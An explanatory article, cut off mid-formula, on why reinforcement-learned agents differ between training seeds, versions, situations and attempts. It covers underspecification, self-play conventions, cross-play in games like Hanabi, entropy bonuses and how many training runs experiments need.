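# How reinforcement-learned agents vary in behaviour, and what this means for predicting their actions

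## What does it mean for an agent's behaviour to vary?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used the method for board games, video games and robot control. Since the early 2020s, AI companies have also used it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Two agents trained by the same procedure can behave differently, and a single agent can act differently from one occasion to the next. Both kinds of variation make an agent's actions harder to predict, though for different reasons.

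### Agents, rewards and policies

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze to show how experiments in the field work. The agent is the program that moves through the maze. Its state is the square it occupies, and its actions are the moves available there. In this example, the environment is a second program that responds to each move with a new state and a reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. One trip from start to goal is an episode.

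The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In the maze, each step of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.99, so an agent that needs 16 steps gets a return of 0.99^15, or about 0.86, while one that needs 200 steps gets about 0.14. Without the discount, both would get a return of 1, and training would not favour the shorter route.

An agent follows a rule called its policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. At a junction, a policy might give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" a probability of 0.1. A policy is deterministic if, in every state, it gives one action a probability of 1. A table can hold the policy for a small maze, but larger problems need a neural network, a mathematical function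 with many adjustable numbers called weights.

Training starts from a policy that is close to random. The agent in the maze example happened to reach the goal in under 200 steps in its first episode, but took so long in its second that its return was effectively zero. After each experience, the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more probable. By the end of training, the agent reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

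The agent in this loop generates its own training data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning people collect the examples beforehand. The squares the agent visits depend on what it has learned so far, and what it learns next depends on those squares. A chance turn early on can therefore change the rest of training. This is one reason why repeating the procedure gives a different agent, and another is that the starting weights are random.

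Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single lab rat, and a training algorithm with all its settings fixed to the rat's subspecies. Lab rats are generally docile, but a researcher may still pick up an ornery one. Similarly, testing a single agent gives good information about that agent but much weaker information about the algorithm and settings that produced it.

### From language model to agent

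A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. On its own it only produces text, but software can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding assistant. The software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model's output is either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply, which can come after hundreds of tool calls. Because every output goes into the next prompt, a small difference near the start can change what the agent does later.

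Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that shape such a model's policy. Developers begin with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, and they keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these comparisons the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer: a gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. What this last stage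 maximises is

average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. As Lambert explains, too much optimisation against its scores eventually makes the language model less useful.

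RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers and to long tasks with tools, where the model is rewarded only after the whole sequence of actions. Training on these long tasks is closer to the maze than RLHF is, because an episode in RLHF is usually a single answer.

### Four kinds of variation

People who say an agent's behaviour varies may mean any of four things, which the table separates by what stays fixed. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run or an attempt.

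| Variation | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Between training runs | The training procedure and its settings | The seed and other chance events, and with them the trained agent |
| Between released versions | The product | The data, the training method or the underlying model, usually on purpose |
| Between situations | The trained agent | The task, its wording or the surroundings |
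| Between attempts | The trained agent and the task | The random choices made while the agent works |

A customer who pays for access to a finished model uses one trained agent, so the other agents that the same procedure might have produced matter little to that customer. Those other agents matter a great deal to a developer planning the next release, because the next agent will come from a new training run. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies with similar returns can still behave differently and fail in different ways. If a developer changes the reward and sees better behaviour, the improvement may therefore be due to luck rather than the new reward.

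*Why2Speak* (2026), for example, trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured the same behavioural score in every model. The first reward gave scores of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the second gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages for the two rewards differ by about 0.06, whereas the scores for the first reward alone span 0.18. A researcher who had trained only once with each reward could have found that either one gave the higher score. The averages are rough, because each comes from only three training runs.

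Language models are trained in several stages, so a new training run can mean repeating all of them or only the later ones. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of an earlier language model called BERT, treats the seed of the initial training on text and the seed of the later fine-tuning as separate sources of randomness. The initial training often takes far more computation. Lambert reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 2.8 million hours of processor time for initial training and 147,000 for reinforcement learning. An experiment that repeats only the later stage misses any variation that repeating the initial training would have added.

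Differences between versions matter to anyone who relies on a product over time, and they can be large even when developers change only part of the training. The Allen Institute for AI changed only the later training stages for the second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct, and according to Lambert the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Developers can also make a new version by training an existing model for longer, as the institute did when it continued the best reinforcement-learning run of Olmo 3 for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Lambert also advises developers to train with several random seeds and look for the strongest result, so a released model may be better than a typical run by chance. The difference between two versions then reflects both the intended change and chance, and outsiders, who see only one model per version, have no good way to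 separate the two.

A policy is mostly meant to make an agent act differently in different situations. An agent that made the same move on every square of a maze would never get out. Variation is a problem when behaviour changes with something that should not matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a request to cancel a subscription but fails when the customer asks to end a plan. The paper uses the term "robustness" for resistance to such changes. Robustness is the property to check before moving an agent to a new workplace or group of users.

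Variation between attempts affects anyone who gives an agent the same job twice. The amount of variation differs a good deal between agents and between sets of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 attempts by agents built on three models, agents were up to 24.9 percentage points more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts than to succeed every time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports much steadier behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times out of five, and never fully solved the other six.

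*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) had already distinguished variation between training runs from variation between repeated executions of a fixed policy. It also covered swings in performance within a single training run, which matter to a developer deciding when to stop training.

### Separating the kinds with numbers

Suppose a training procedure is equally likely to produce either of two agents. Agent A succeeds at a task 90% of the time and agent B 50% of the time. If we train one agent and let it attempt the task once, it will succeed with probability 0.7.

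An outcome that is either success (1) or failure (0), with success probability p, has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Part of this variance lies within the agents, since neither is perfectly consistent. A's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for an average of 0.17. The rest lies between the agents. Each agent's success rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. The two parts add up to 0.21, as the law of total variance says they must. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same law to separate differences between test questions from differences between repeated answers.

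More attempts with the same agent will never reduce the between-agent part. If a tester draws one agent and averages 100 attempts, the within-agent part shrinks to 0.0017 but the between-agent part stays at 0.04, so the tester's estimate of how well the procedure works will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. If the tester trains 100 agents and gives each a single attempt, the typical error falls to about 5 points. A customer who already has agent B, however, wants to know B's own success rate, and 100 attempts with B are the right way to find it.

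The total variance does not show how much lies within agents and how much between them. It would again be 0.21 if every agent succeeded 70% of the time, with all of it within agents. It would also be 0.21 if 70% of agents always succeeded and the rest always failed, but then all of it would be between agents. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails on particular tasks can have the same accuracy score as one that fails equally often at random. In the GPT-6 Astra results, 87.2% of attempts fully succeeded, which gives a variance of about 0.112. Roughly 0.105 of that lies between tasks and only 0.006 between attempts at the same task, so the choice of task accounts for nearly all of this agent's variation.

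An experiment has to repeat both training and testing to separate variation between training runs from variation between attempts by the same model. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) does this for two model sizes, training each with three seeds and testing every resulting model with three further seeds. The amount of variation also depends on which behaviour the experiment measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between three training seeds than with any change of data or method in the study, but all three models wrote their reasoning in Greek every time, as intended, and at a similar length.

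### Variable and unpredictable

An agent's behaviour can vary and still be predictable over many attempts. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but in 6,000 throws the number of sixes will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Similarly, Agent A's operator cannot predict which attempts will fail, but can plan for about 100 failures in every 1,000, as long as the tasks stay the same and one failure does not cause others. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate.

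Behaviour that never varies can still be hard to predict. A chess program with no random element always plays the same move in the same position, yet its programmers often have to run it to find out what the move is. Patterson and colleagues found a learned example in Cliff World, a simple simulated task with a heavy penalty for falling. They trained agents with DQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the return of each action, and a few of the agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. It was surprising that training produced such agents, but anyone who had watched one for a few episodes could forecast its next episode perfectly.

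How predictable an agent is therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster knows a die's frequencies before the first throw but has to estimate an agent's from a sample, and a small sample can miss rare behaviour. In another simulated task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of the DQN agents performed very badly. A researcher who trained ten agents there would have had roughly a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones.

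## Why do training runs with the same reward end in different strategies?

Two training runs with the same reward, environment and settings can still produce agents with different strategies. Often several strategies earn the same highest reward, and chance events during training determine which one an agent learns. These events sometimes leave an agent with a worse strategy than it could have learned. When several agents learn together, they also come to rely on each other's habits, which an agent from another training run will not share.

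### Policies that earn the same return

Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the goal, one to the left and one to the right. A policy earns the same return whether it always takes one route, chooses by coin toss, or goes left three times in four. Training aims for the highest return, and all these policies achieve it, so the reward doesn't favour any of them.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four versions of AlphaZero, each trained from a different seed. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, some versions settled on the Berlin defence, in which Black brings out a knight, as Black's main reply. Others settled on the more traditional reply of pushing a pawn against White's bishop. Chess theorists see no major difference between the two replies.

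Simulated robots differ in the same way. Hussing and colleagues trained three agents with the same algorithm to make a simulated cheetah run. One started with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

When agents meet the training objective equally well but behave differently elsewhere, the problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found it in every application it examined, though it studied predictive models, not agents. Models with equally good scores on ordinary test data performed differently in stress tests. The stress-test results could depend on choices that developers had made for convenience, such as how to set the initial weights. Underspecification is different from the more familiar problem of a change in conditions making every model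 worse to the same degree.

Multiplicity is also called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into data modelling in 2001. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and defined it in two parts. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every measure of performance. They exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a chosen amount on some other measure that matters. For the maze, the first measure could be the return and the second how often the agent goes left. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so it is useful that the tolerance includes near-ties as well as ties. Ganesh and colleagues class the seed as an arbitrary choice, meaning that developers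 can learn its effect only by training the model and examining the result.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the term more narrowly, for policies that take the same action in every relevant state but differ internally, for instance in how much weight they give to fuel or to position. They note that when a task has several optimal policies, these usually follow different strategies. This section is about that wider case.

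A tie in reward makes different strategies possible but doesn't guarantee them. If every training run broke the tie by the same rule, such as preferring left, they would all learn the same strategy. They learn different strategies because training is partly random.

### How early luck reinforces itself

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms most often used for RLHF, adjust a policy directly. Take an agent with two actions that both pay a reward of 1. The agent keeps a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: an action's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all actions. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. After the agent acts, the training procedure changes every score:

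new score = old score + step size × (reward − baseline) × (sampled − probability),

where "sampled" is 1 for the action the agent just took and 0 for any other. The baseline is a number that developers may subtract from the reward. Let the step size be 1 and leave the baseline at 0.

Suppose the agent happens to take action 1. Its score rises by 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the score of action 2 falls by 0.50. The probability of action 1 is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.73. Action 2 would have given the same reward, but the agent did not try it. On the next step the agent has a 73% chance of taking action 1 again, and doing so would raise its probability to 0.82.

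The effect is weaker than it appears from these numbers. If the agent takes action 2 on the second step, the scores change more than if it takes action 1 again, because action 2 is now less likely, and the probability of action 1 drops to 0.39. The two possible changes in score cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities. With only two equally good actions, the policy therefore drifts at random, with no steady push toward either.

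Adding a worse action creates that push. Suppose two good actions each give a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while a bad action gives 0 and has a probability of 0.2, so the average reward is 0.8. On average, each action's score changes by its probability times its reward minus 0.8. The first good action gains 0.10, the second gains 0.06 and the bad one loses 0.16. The first gains more than the second only because the agent takes it more often. Its lead keeps growing until the agent has almost stopped taking the bad action, and by then the probabilities of the two good actions can be far apart.

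*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses the same process in GRPO, a policy-gradient method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the policy initially gave every output the same probability. One correct output still came to dominate, and which one depended on chance differences in how often each was sampled. An output that falls behind is unlikely to recover. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups, and training cannot reinforce an answer that does not appear. The paper also proves that every policy that gives only correct answers achieves the maximum possible score, so the objective never restores correct answers that have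 become rare.

The baseline affects how much an update raises or lowers the probability of the action the agent just took. In the two-action example, a baseline of 0.5 would have moved the probability of action 1 to 0.62 instead of 0.73. A baseline of 1, which is the average reward, would have left it at 0.50, and a baseline of 2 would have cut it to 0.27. The baseline doesn't change the average update, and researchers long treated it as a way to reduce noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that it can also affect which action a training run settles on. They compared a low and a high baseline that produced equally noisy updates, on a task with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline settled on the action with a reward of 0.7, while all 15 with the high baseline reached the best action, though more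 slowly.

These experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare choices cause large updates. Chung and colleagues also tested it on a task with two actions, whose rewards were 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. They did 100 training runs at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs got stuck on the action with reward 0. The two actions were not tied in this task, so early luck alone had trapped those agents in a bad strategy.

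Whether an agent can stay in such a trap forever depends on how fast the probability of its other actions shrinks. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses this rate for an agent that keeps sampling one action. Under the plain policy gradient, the probability of choosing anything else shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t samples. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually, and the paper proves that it almost surely finds the best action. Under the natural policy gradient, the probability can shrink so fast that the sum is finite, and there is a real chance that the agent never tries anything else. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural version also finds an optimal policy if the baseline is the current policy's average reward, and links this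 to weaker commitment. Both guarantees assume endless training, so a real run may stop before the agent escapes. A baseline also doesn't determine which of several equally rewarded strategies wins, since GRPO subtracts an average reward and the winner is still arbitrary.

### Different starting weights, different data

Many agents, such as those trained with DQN, choose actions by estimating the return from each one. Early in training these estimates are mostly wrong, and the errors depend on the network's random initial weights. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one agent's network starts with estimates of 1.0 and 0.9 for them, and another's starts with 0.9 and 1.0. If both agents take the action with the higher estimate, they choose different actions, reach different states and learn from different data.

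The size of the effect depends on how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimated values. Some methods make an action's probability proportional to e^(value / temperature). At a temperature of 0.01, the first agent takes the first action more than 99.99% of the time and the second agent almost never takes it. At a temperature of 1, the first agent takes it 52% of the time and the second 48%. A theorem by Hussing and colleagues implies that the KL divergence between two such policies is at most twice the largest disagreement between their value estimates, divided by the temperature.

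Networks disagree even when they learn from the same data, so different data cannot be the whole explanation. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari video games. One network in each pair played the game. The other started from different weights and learned only from the first one's experience, in the same order. After 100 million steps, the two disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for actions the playing network usually chose, but matched less well for actions it seldom tried.

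Some of that disagreement must be harmless, since at many moments in a game the choice of action hardly matters. In Pong, most actions have no lasting consequences, and the passive network played well. In most games, however, it played far worse than its partner, probably because an agent corrects its mistakes by acting on them. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets a disappointing result and lowers the estimate. The passive network could not test its estimates this way, and in about 12 of the games it greatly overrated some actions, with the error growing as training went on.

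Even when an agent learns from its own play, underestimates of an action's value are harder to correct than overestimates. The agent rarely takes an action it underrates, so it rarely gets evidence that the action is good unless it explores. Two training runs can therefore each end with accurate estimates for their own strategy and poor ones for the other's.

### Conventions between agents that train together

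When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so an arbitrary habit in one can increase the other's reward for a matching habit. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a simple example. Two players each choose a or b, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Agents often train for such games by self-play, in which the learner plays with copies of itself. One training run may end with both players choosing a, and another with both choosing b. If a player from the first run is then paired with a player from the second, both will get 0, though each had a perfect record in training.

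Chess is a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, MacQueen and Wright explain, self-play that reaches an equilibrium produces a strategy that guarantees its expected score against any opponent. Two chess agents trained to equilibrium can therefore prefer different openings without either having a lower expected score.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers, nine that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff. Otherwise they receive nothing.

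In self-play, both agents start by pulling levers at random, so whichever lever one agent pulls, its partner has a one-in-ten chance of pulling the same one. Each of the nine levers that give a reward of 1 for a match is worth 0.1 on average, and the tenth, which gives 0.9, is worth 0.09. Suppose one agent's probability of pulling lever 4 rises to 0.2 by chance. Lever 4 is now worth 0.2 to its partner, and every other lever is worth less than 0.09. The partner shifts towards lever 4, which makes that lever more valuable to the first agent. Eventually both pull lever 4 every time and earn the maximum reward of 1. Another training run may settle on any of the other eight levers that give 1. Two agents from separate runs will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, which is the only one that strangers can single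 out.

Pairing agents from separate training runs in this way is called cross-play. For two pairs of agents, A and B, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, define the cross-play score as

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where J is the average return and A₁ is the agent from pair A that plays in the first seat. If A always pulls lever 4 and B always pulls lever 7, both terms are 0. Researchers usually average this score over many pairs and compare it with the self-play score, which agents get with their training partners. A large gap means that the agents depend on conventions they cannot share with outsiders.

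Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, using SAD, then the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and must play the cards of each colour in order. Good players agree on what a hint implies beyond its literal content. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

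These agents differed in architecture as well as seed, because they came from four network architectures with three seeds each. The same paper reports a stronger self-play agent whose score fell only from 23.99 in self-play to 20.99 when paired with agents that differed only in seed, but the researchers had picked that agent for its good cross-play. The drop was larger when Forkel and colleagues trained four agents with one architecture and one standard algorithm, changing only the seed. Their average score fell from 24.51 in self-play to 15.45 in cross-play, and in the four-player game it fell from 24.59 to 0.31. The seed alone can therefore make agents incompatible, and how often it does so depends on the training method and the game.

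### Training for unfamiliar partners

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, removes the benefit of arbitrary conventions during training. It uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping red and blue everywhere in Hanabi. Ordinary self-play maximises J(A₁, A₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(A₁, φ(A₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random and φ(A₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. In the lever game, an agent that pulls lever 4 is paired with a partner that pulls any of the nine equal levers, so it earns 0.11 on average. No relabelling changes the tenth lever, so pulling it earns 0.9, and Other-Play agents learned to pull it.

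The Hanabi experiments combined Other-Play with SAD and with an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable. The table gives average scores for 12 agents per method.

| Method | With training partner | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

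Both additions helped while barely reducing performance in self-play. However, Other-Play did not remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are swapped. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and Forkel and colleagues point out that a game can have several incompatible policies that are all optimal under Other-Play.

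Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with the strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, to reduce the effect of luck in the cards. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The sample is small and none of the players were experts, but the result suggests that conventions from self-play are a problem for human partners too.

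Companies that agree on a method will still write their own code, so training one program with several seeds may be too easy a test of whether their agents can work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as the network type, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds, for 176 policies in total. They discarded 11 implementations whose self-play scores were too low. Among the rest, agents from different seeds of the same implementation scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Implementation details therefore added little to the variation between seeds. However, they tested only one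 game and one base algorithm, and one team wrote all the implementations, so these may resemble each other more than those of rival companies would.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues got independently produced agents to cooperate without changing any network's weights. They gave language models the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The models could test a program only against itself, but were told to write one that would work with independently written partners. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded prompts. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with others. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with themselves and 137 with others. Programs by different models also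 worked well together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In Hanabi, GPT-6 Astra's programs were compatible but weaker, scoring about 19.5 points.

Chirra and colleagues accept that the models may cooperate well partly because they learned similar things from similar text. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens when asked, so it had probably not memorised solutions. The goal in the instructions clearly mattered too. When asked to maximise the self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with themselves, but the gap between that score and their score with other programs was larger. Shared knowledge was not enough to make programs compatible when the objective rewarded private conventions.

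### When training runs should converge

Training runs are most likely to end in the same strategy if there is only one best policy. Developers can create one by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In the maze with two equal routes, the coin-toss policy then scores higher than any other. Lochab and colleagues similarly prove that when a problem has several correct answers and the bonus is small enough, the only optimal policy gives every correct answer the same probability. They warn that in practice the bonus can also make wrong answers more likely.

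Forkel and colleagues prove that in cooperative games a large enough entropy bonus leads training to the same policy from any starting point. The proof assumes that the policy is stored in a table and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. They also covered noisy steps in an earlier version, but found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture. Their experiments with neural networks fit the theory well. In two-player Hanabi, they raised the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and had each trained agent always take its most probable action. The cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.5.

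The bonus does not work in every game. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. Alice can send one of two signals with no agreed meaning, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. When showing the animal takes 3 points, agents trained with a large bonus learn to show it and earn 7, which is the best policy for agents that have not trained together. When it takes 8, showing would still earn 2, which is more than quitting, but the bonus makes Bob act so randomly during training that Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents barely learned to play.

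Even when a task has a single best policy, an agent may never find it, as happened in the training runs that locked onto a worthless action. Chung and colleagues prove that, for simple choices between actions, an agent will converge on the best one if it keeps sampling every action often enough. No agent can try every action in every situation in a large environment, but wider exploration still helps. Ostrovski and colleagues found that their passive networks came closer to the playing networks' scores when the playing networks acted more randomly, because the shared data then covered more of the alternatives.

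Finally, a shared guide can lead training runs to similar strategies. Chirra and colleagues trained Hanabi agents by self-play while rewarding them for matching the moves of a program that a language model had written from human players' conventions. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, the agents averaged 24.14 with one another and 21.97 with a separate bot that follows those conventions. Training with a large entropy bonus and no guide also led to a shared convention, but not the one that people use. Those agents scored 24.43 with one another and only 4.41 with the bot.

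A shared starting model can have a similar effect. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a language model three times to carry out machine-learning tasks, starting from the same fine-tuned model and changing the order of the tasks and the random sampling. The three agents succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks. Similar success rates do not prove similar strategies, though, and 100 updates may not have been enough to move the agents far from their common start. In *Why2Speak*, repeating only the reinforcement-learning stage was enough to change the sign of some scores between seeds. Each of those scores was statistically significant against that model's own controls, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain the change.

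## How large are the differences between training runs, and can they be reduced?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents with very different returns, and the size of the difference depends on the algorithm and the task. For years researchers mainly responded by training more agents and using better statistics, which measures the differences more accurately but doesn't reduce them. In 2026 a new training method made separately trained agents behave much more alike, but they earned lower returns and took longer to train.

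### Early evidence from returns

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to train ten agents to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the random seed. They then split the agents into two groups of five and averaged each group's returns throughout training. One group did so much better that a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally be strong evidence that the groups came from different algorithms. A researcher comparing two algorithms with five runs each could therefore mistake a difference between seeds for an improvement in the algorithm.

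Ten agents can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues report only one of them, so their result shows that such an accident can happen but not how often. Earlier that year, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had made the same comparison with TRPO and a second algorithm, DDPG, and found that two averages of five could disagree. Few researchers at the time trained even five agents per group. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

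Some combinations of algorithm and task varied much less. TRPO agents averaged a return of 2,965 on a hopping task, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,854 to 3,076. (If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average.) DDPG agents averaged 5,037 on the cheetah task, with a much wider interval, from 3,664 to 6,574. On a walking task, a third algorithm, ACKTR, scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the interval for that difference ran from 81% lower to 112% higher, so it was unclear from the experiment which algorithm was better.

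Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, looked at variation between attempts as well as between training runs. They trained ten agents for each combination of three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO2) and five Atari games, and had each agent play its game 100 times. With A2C on Q\*bert, individual agents tended to score either low or high. The average, 2,425 points, was among the scores they were least likely to get. ACKTR and PPO2 agents did not show this split, so the game was probably not the cause.

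Clary and colleagues pooled the scores of all ten agents in Space Invaders and found two clusters, which suggests that the training runs differed. In another case, all ten agents had similar distributions of scores. A researcher who watched only a few games by each agent would have seen different averages and might have attributed the difference to the seed, when in fact each agent's scores varied from game to game.

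Scores can also vary widely when their average is known precisely. PPO2 agents averaged 209.3 points in Breakout, with a standard error of only 3.2, yet their scores covered almost the whole range possible on the first level. The standard error measures how precisely researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add games even though the scores remain just as spread out. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution. Playing the extra games this requires takes far less computation than training more agents.

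### How many training runs are enough?

With n training runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average return is

average ± t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the returns and t is a multiplier that corrects for estimating s from a small sample. Patterson and colleagues give t as 4.303 for three training runs and 2.262 for ten. The interval therefore extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the average with three training runs, and about 0.7 with ten.

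This formula assumes that returns follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but they often do not. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The most common return was about −450, but some agents got about −250, so the average of about −425 described neither group well.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to write reinforcement-learning algorithms, reports the same problem in a version of Mountain Car where every failure scores −200. With one of its algorithms, each training run either failed or reached a return of about −130. Two runs happened to fail in a set of three and also in a set of ten, so the average return was −178.6 over three runs but −144.9 over ten.

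Researchers can also calculate how many training runs they need to detect a difference between two algorithms. The answer depends on the size of the difference, δ, and on how much the measured difference varies from one pair of training runs to the next. If V is the variance of that measured difference, the number of pairs needed is about

7.85 × V / δ².

If the scores of two algorithms vary independently between training runs with standard deviation s, each algorithm needs about 16 × (s/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to language models whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and a 2-point gain about 99.

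Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, examined where V comes from. The experiment compared an agent that had a memory with one that did not, on a task that involved finding a red ball on small maps. It trained each type with 30 seeds and then tested every agent three more times. For one type of agent, the variance of the average score is

(seed variance) / S + (seed–map variance) / (S × M) + (test noise) / (S × M × R),

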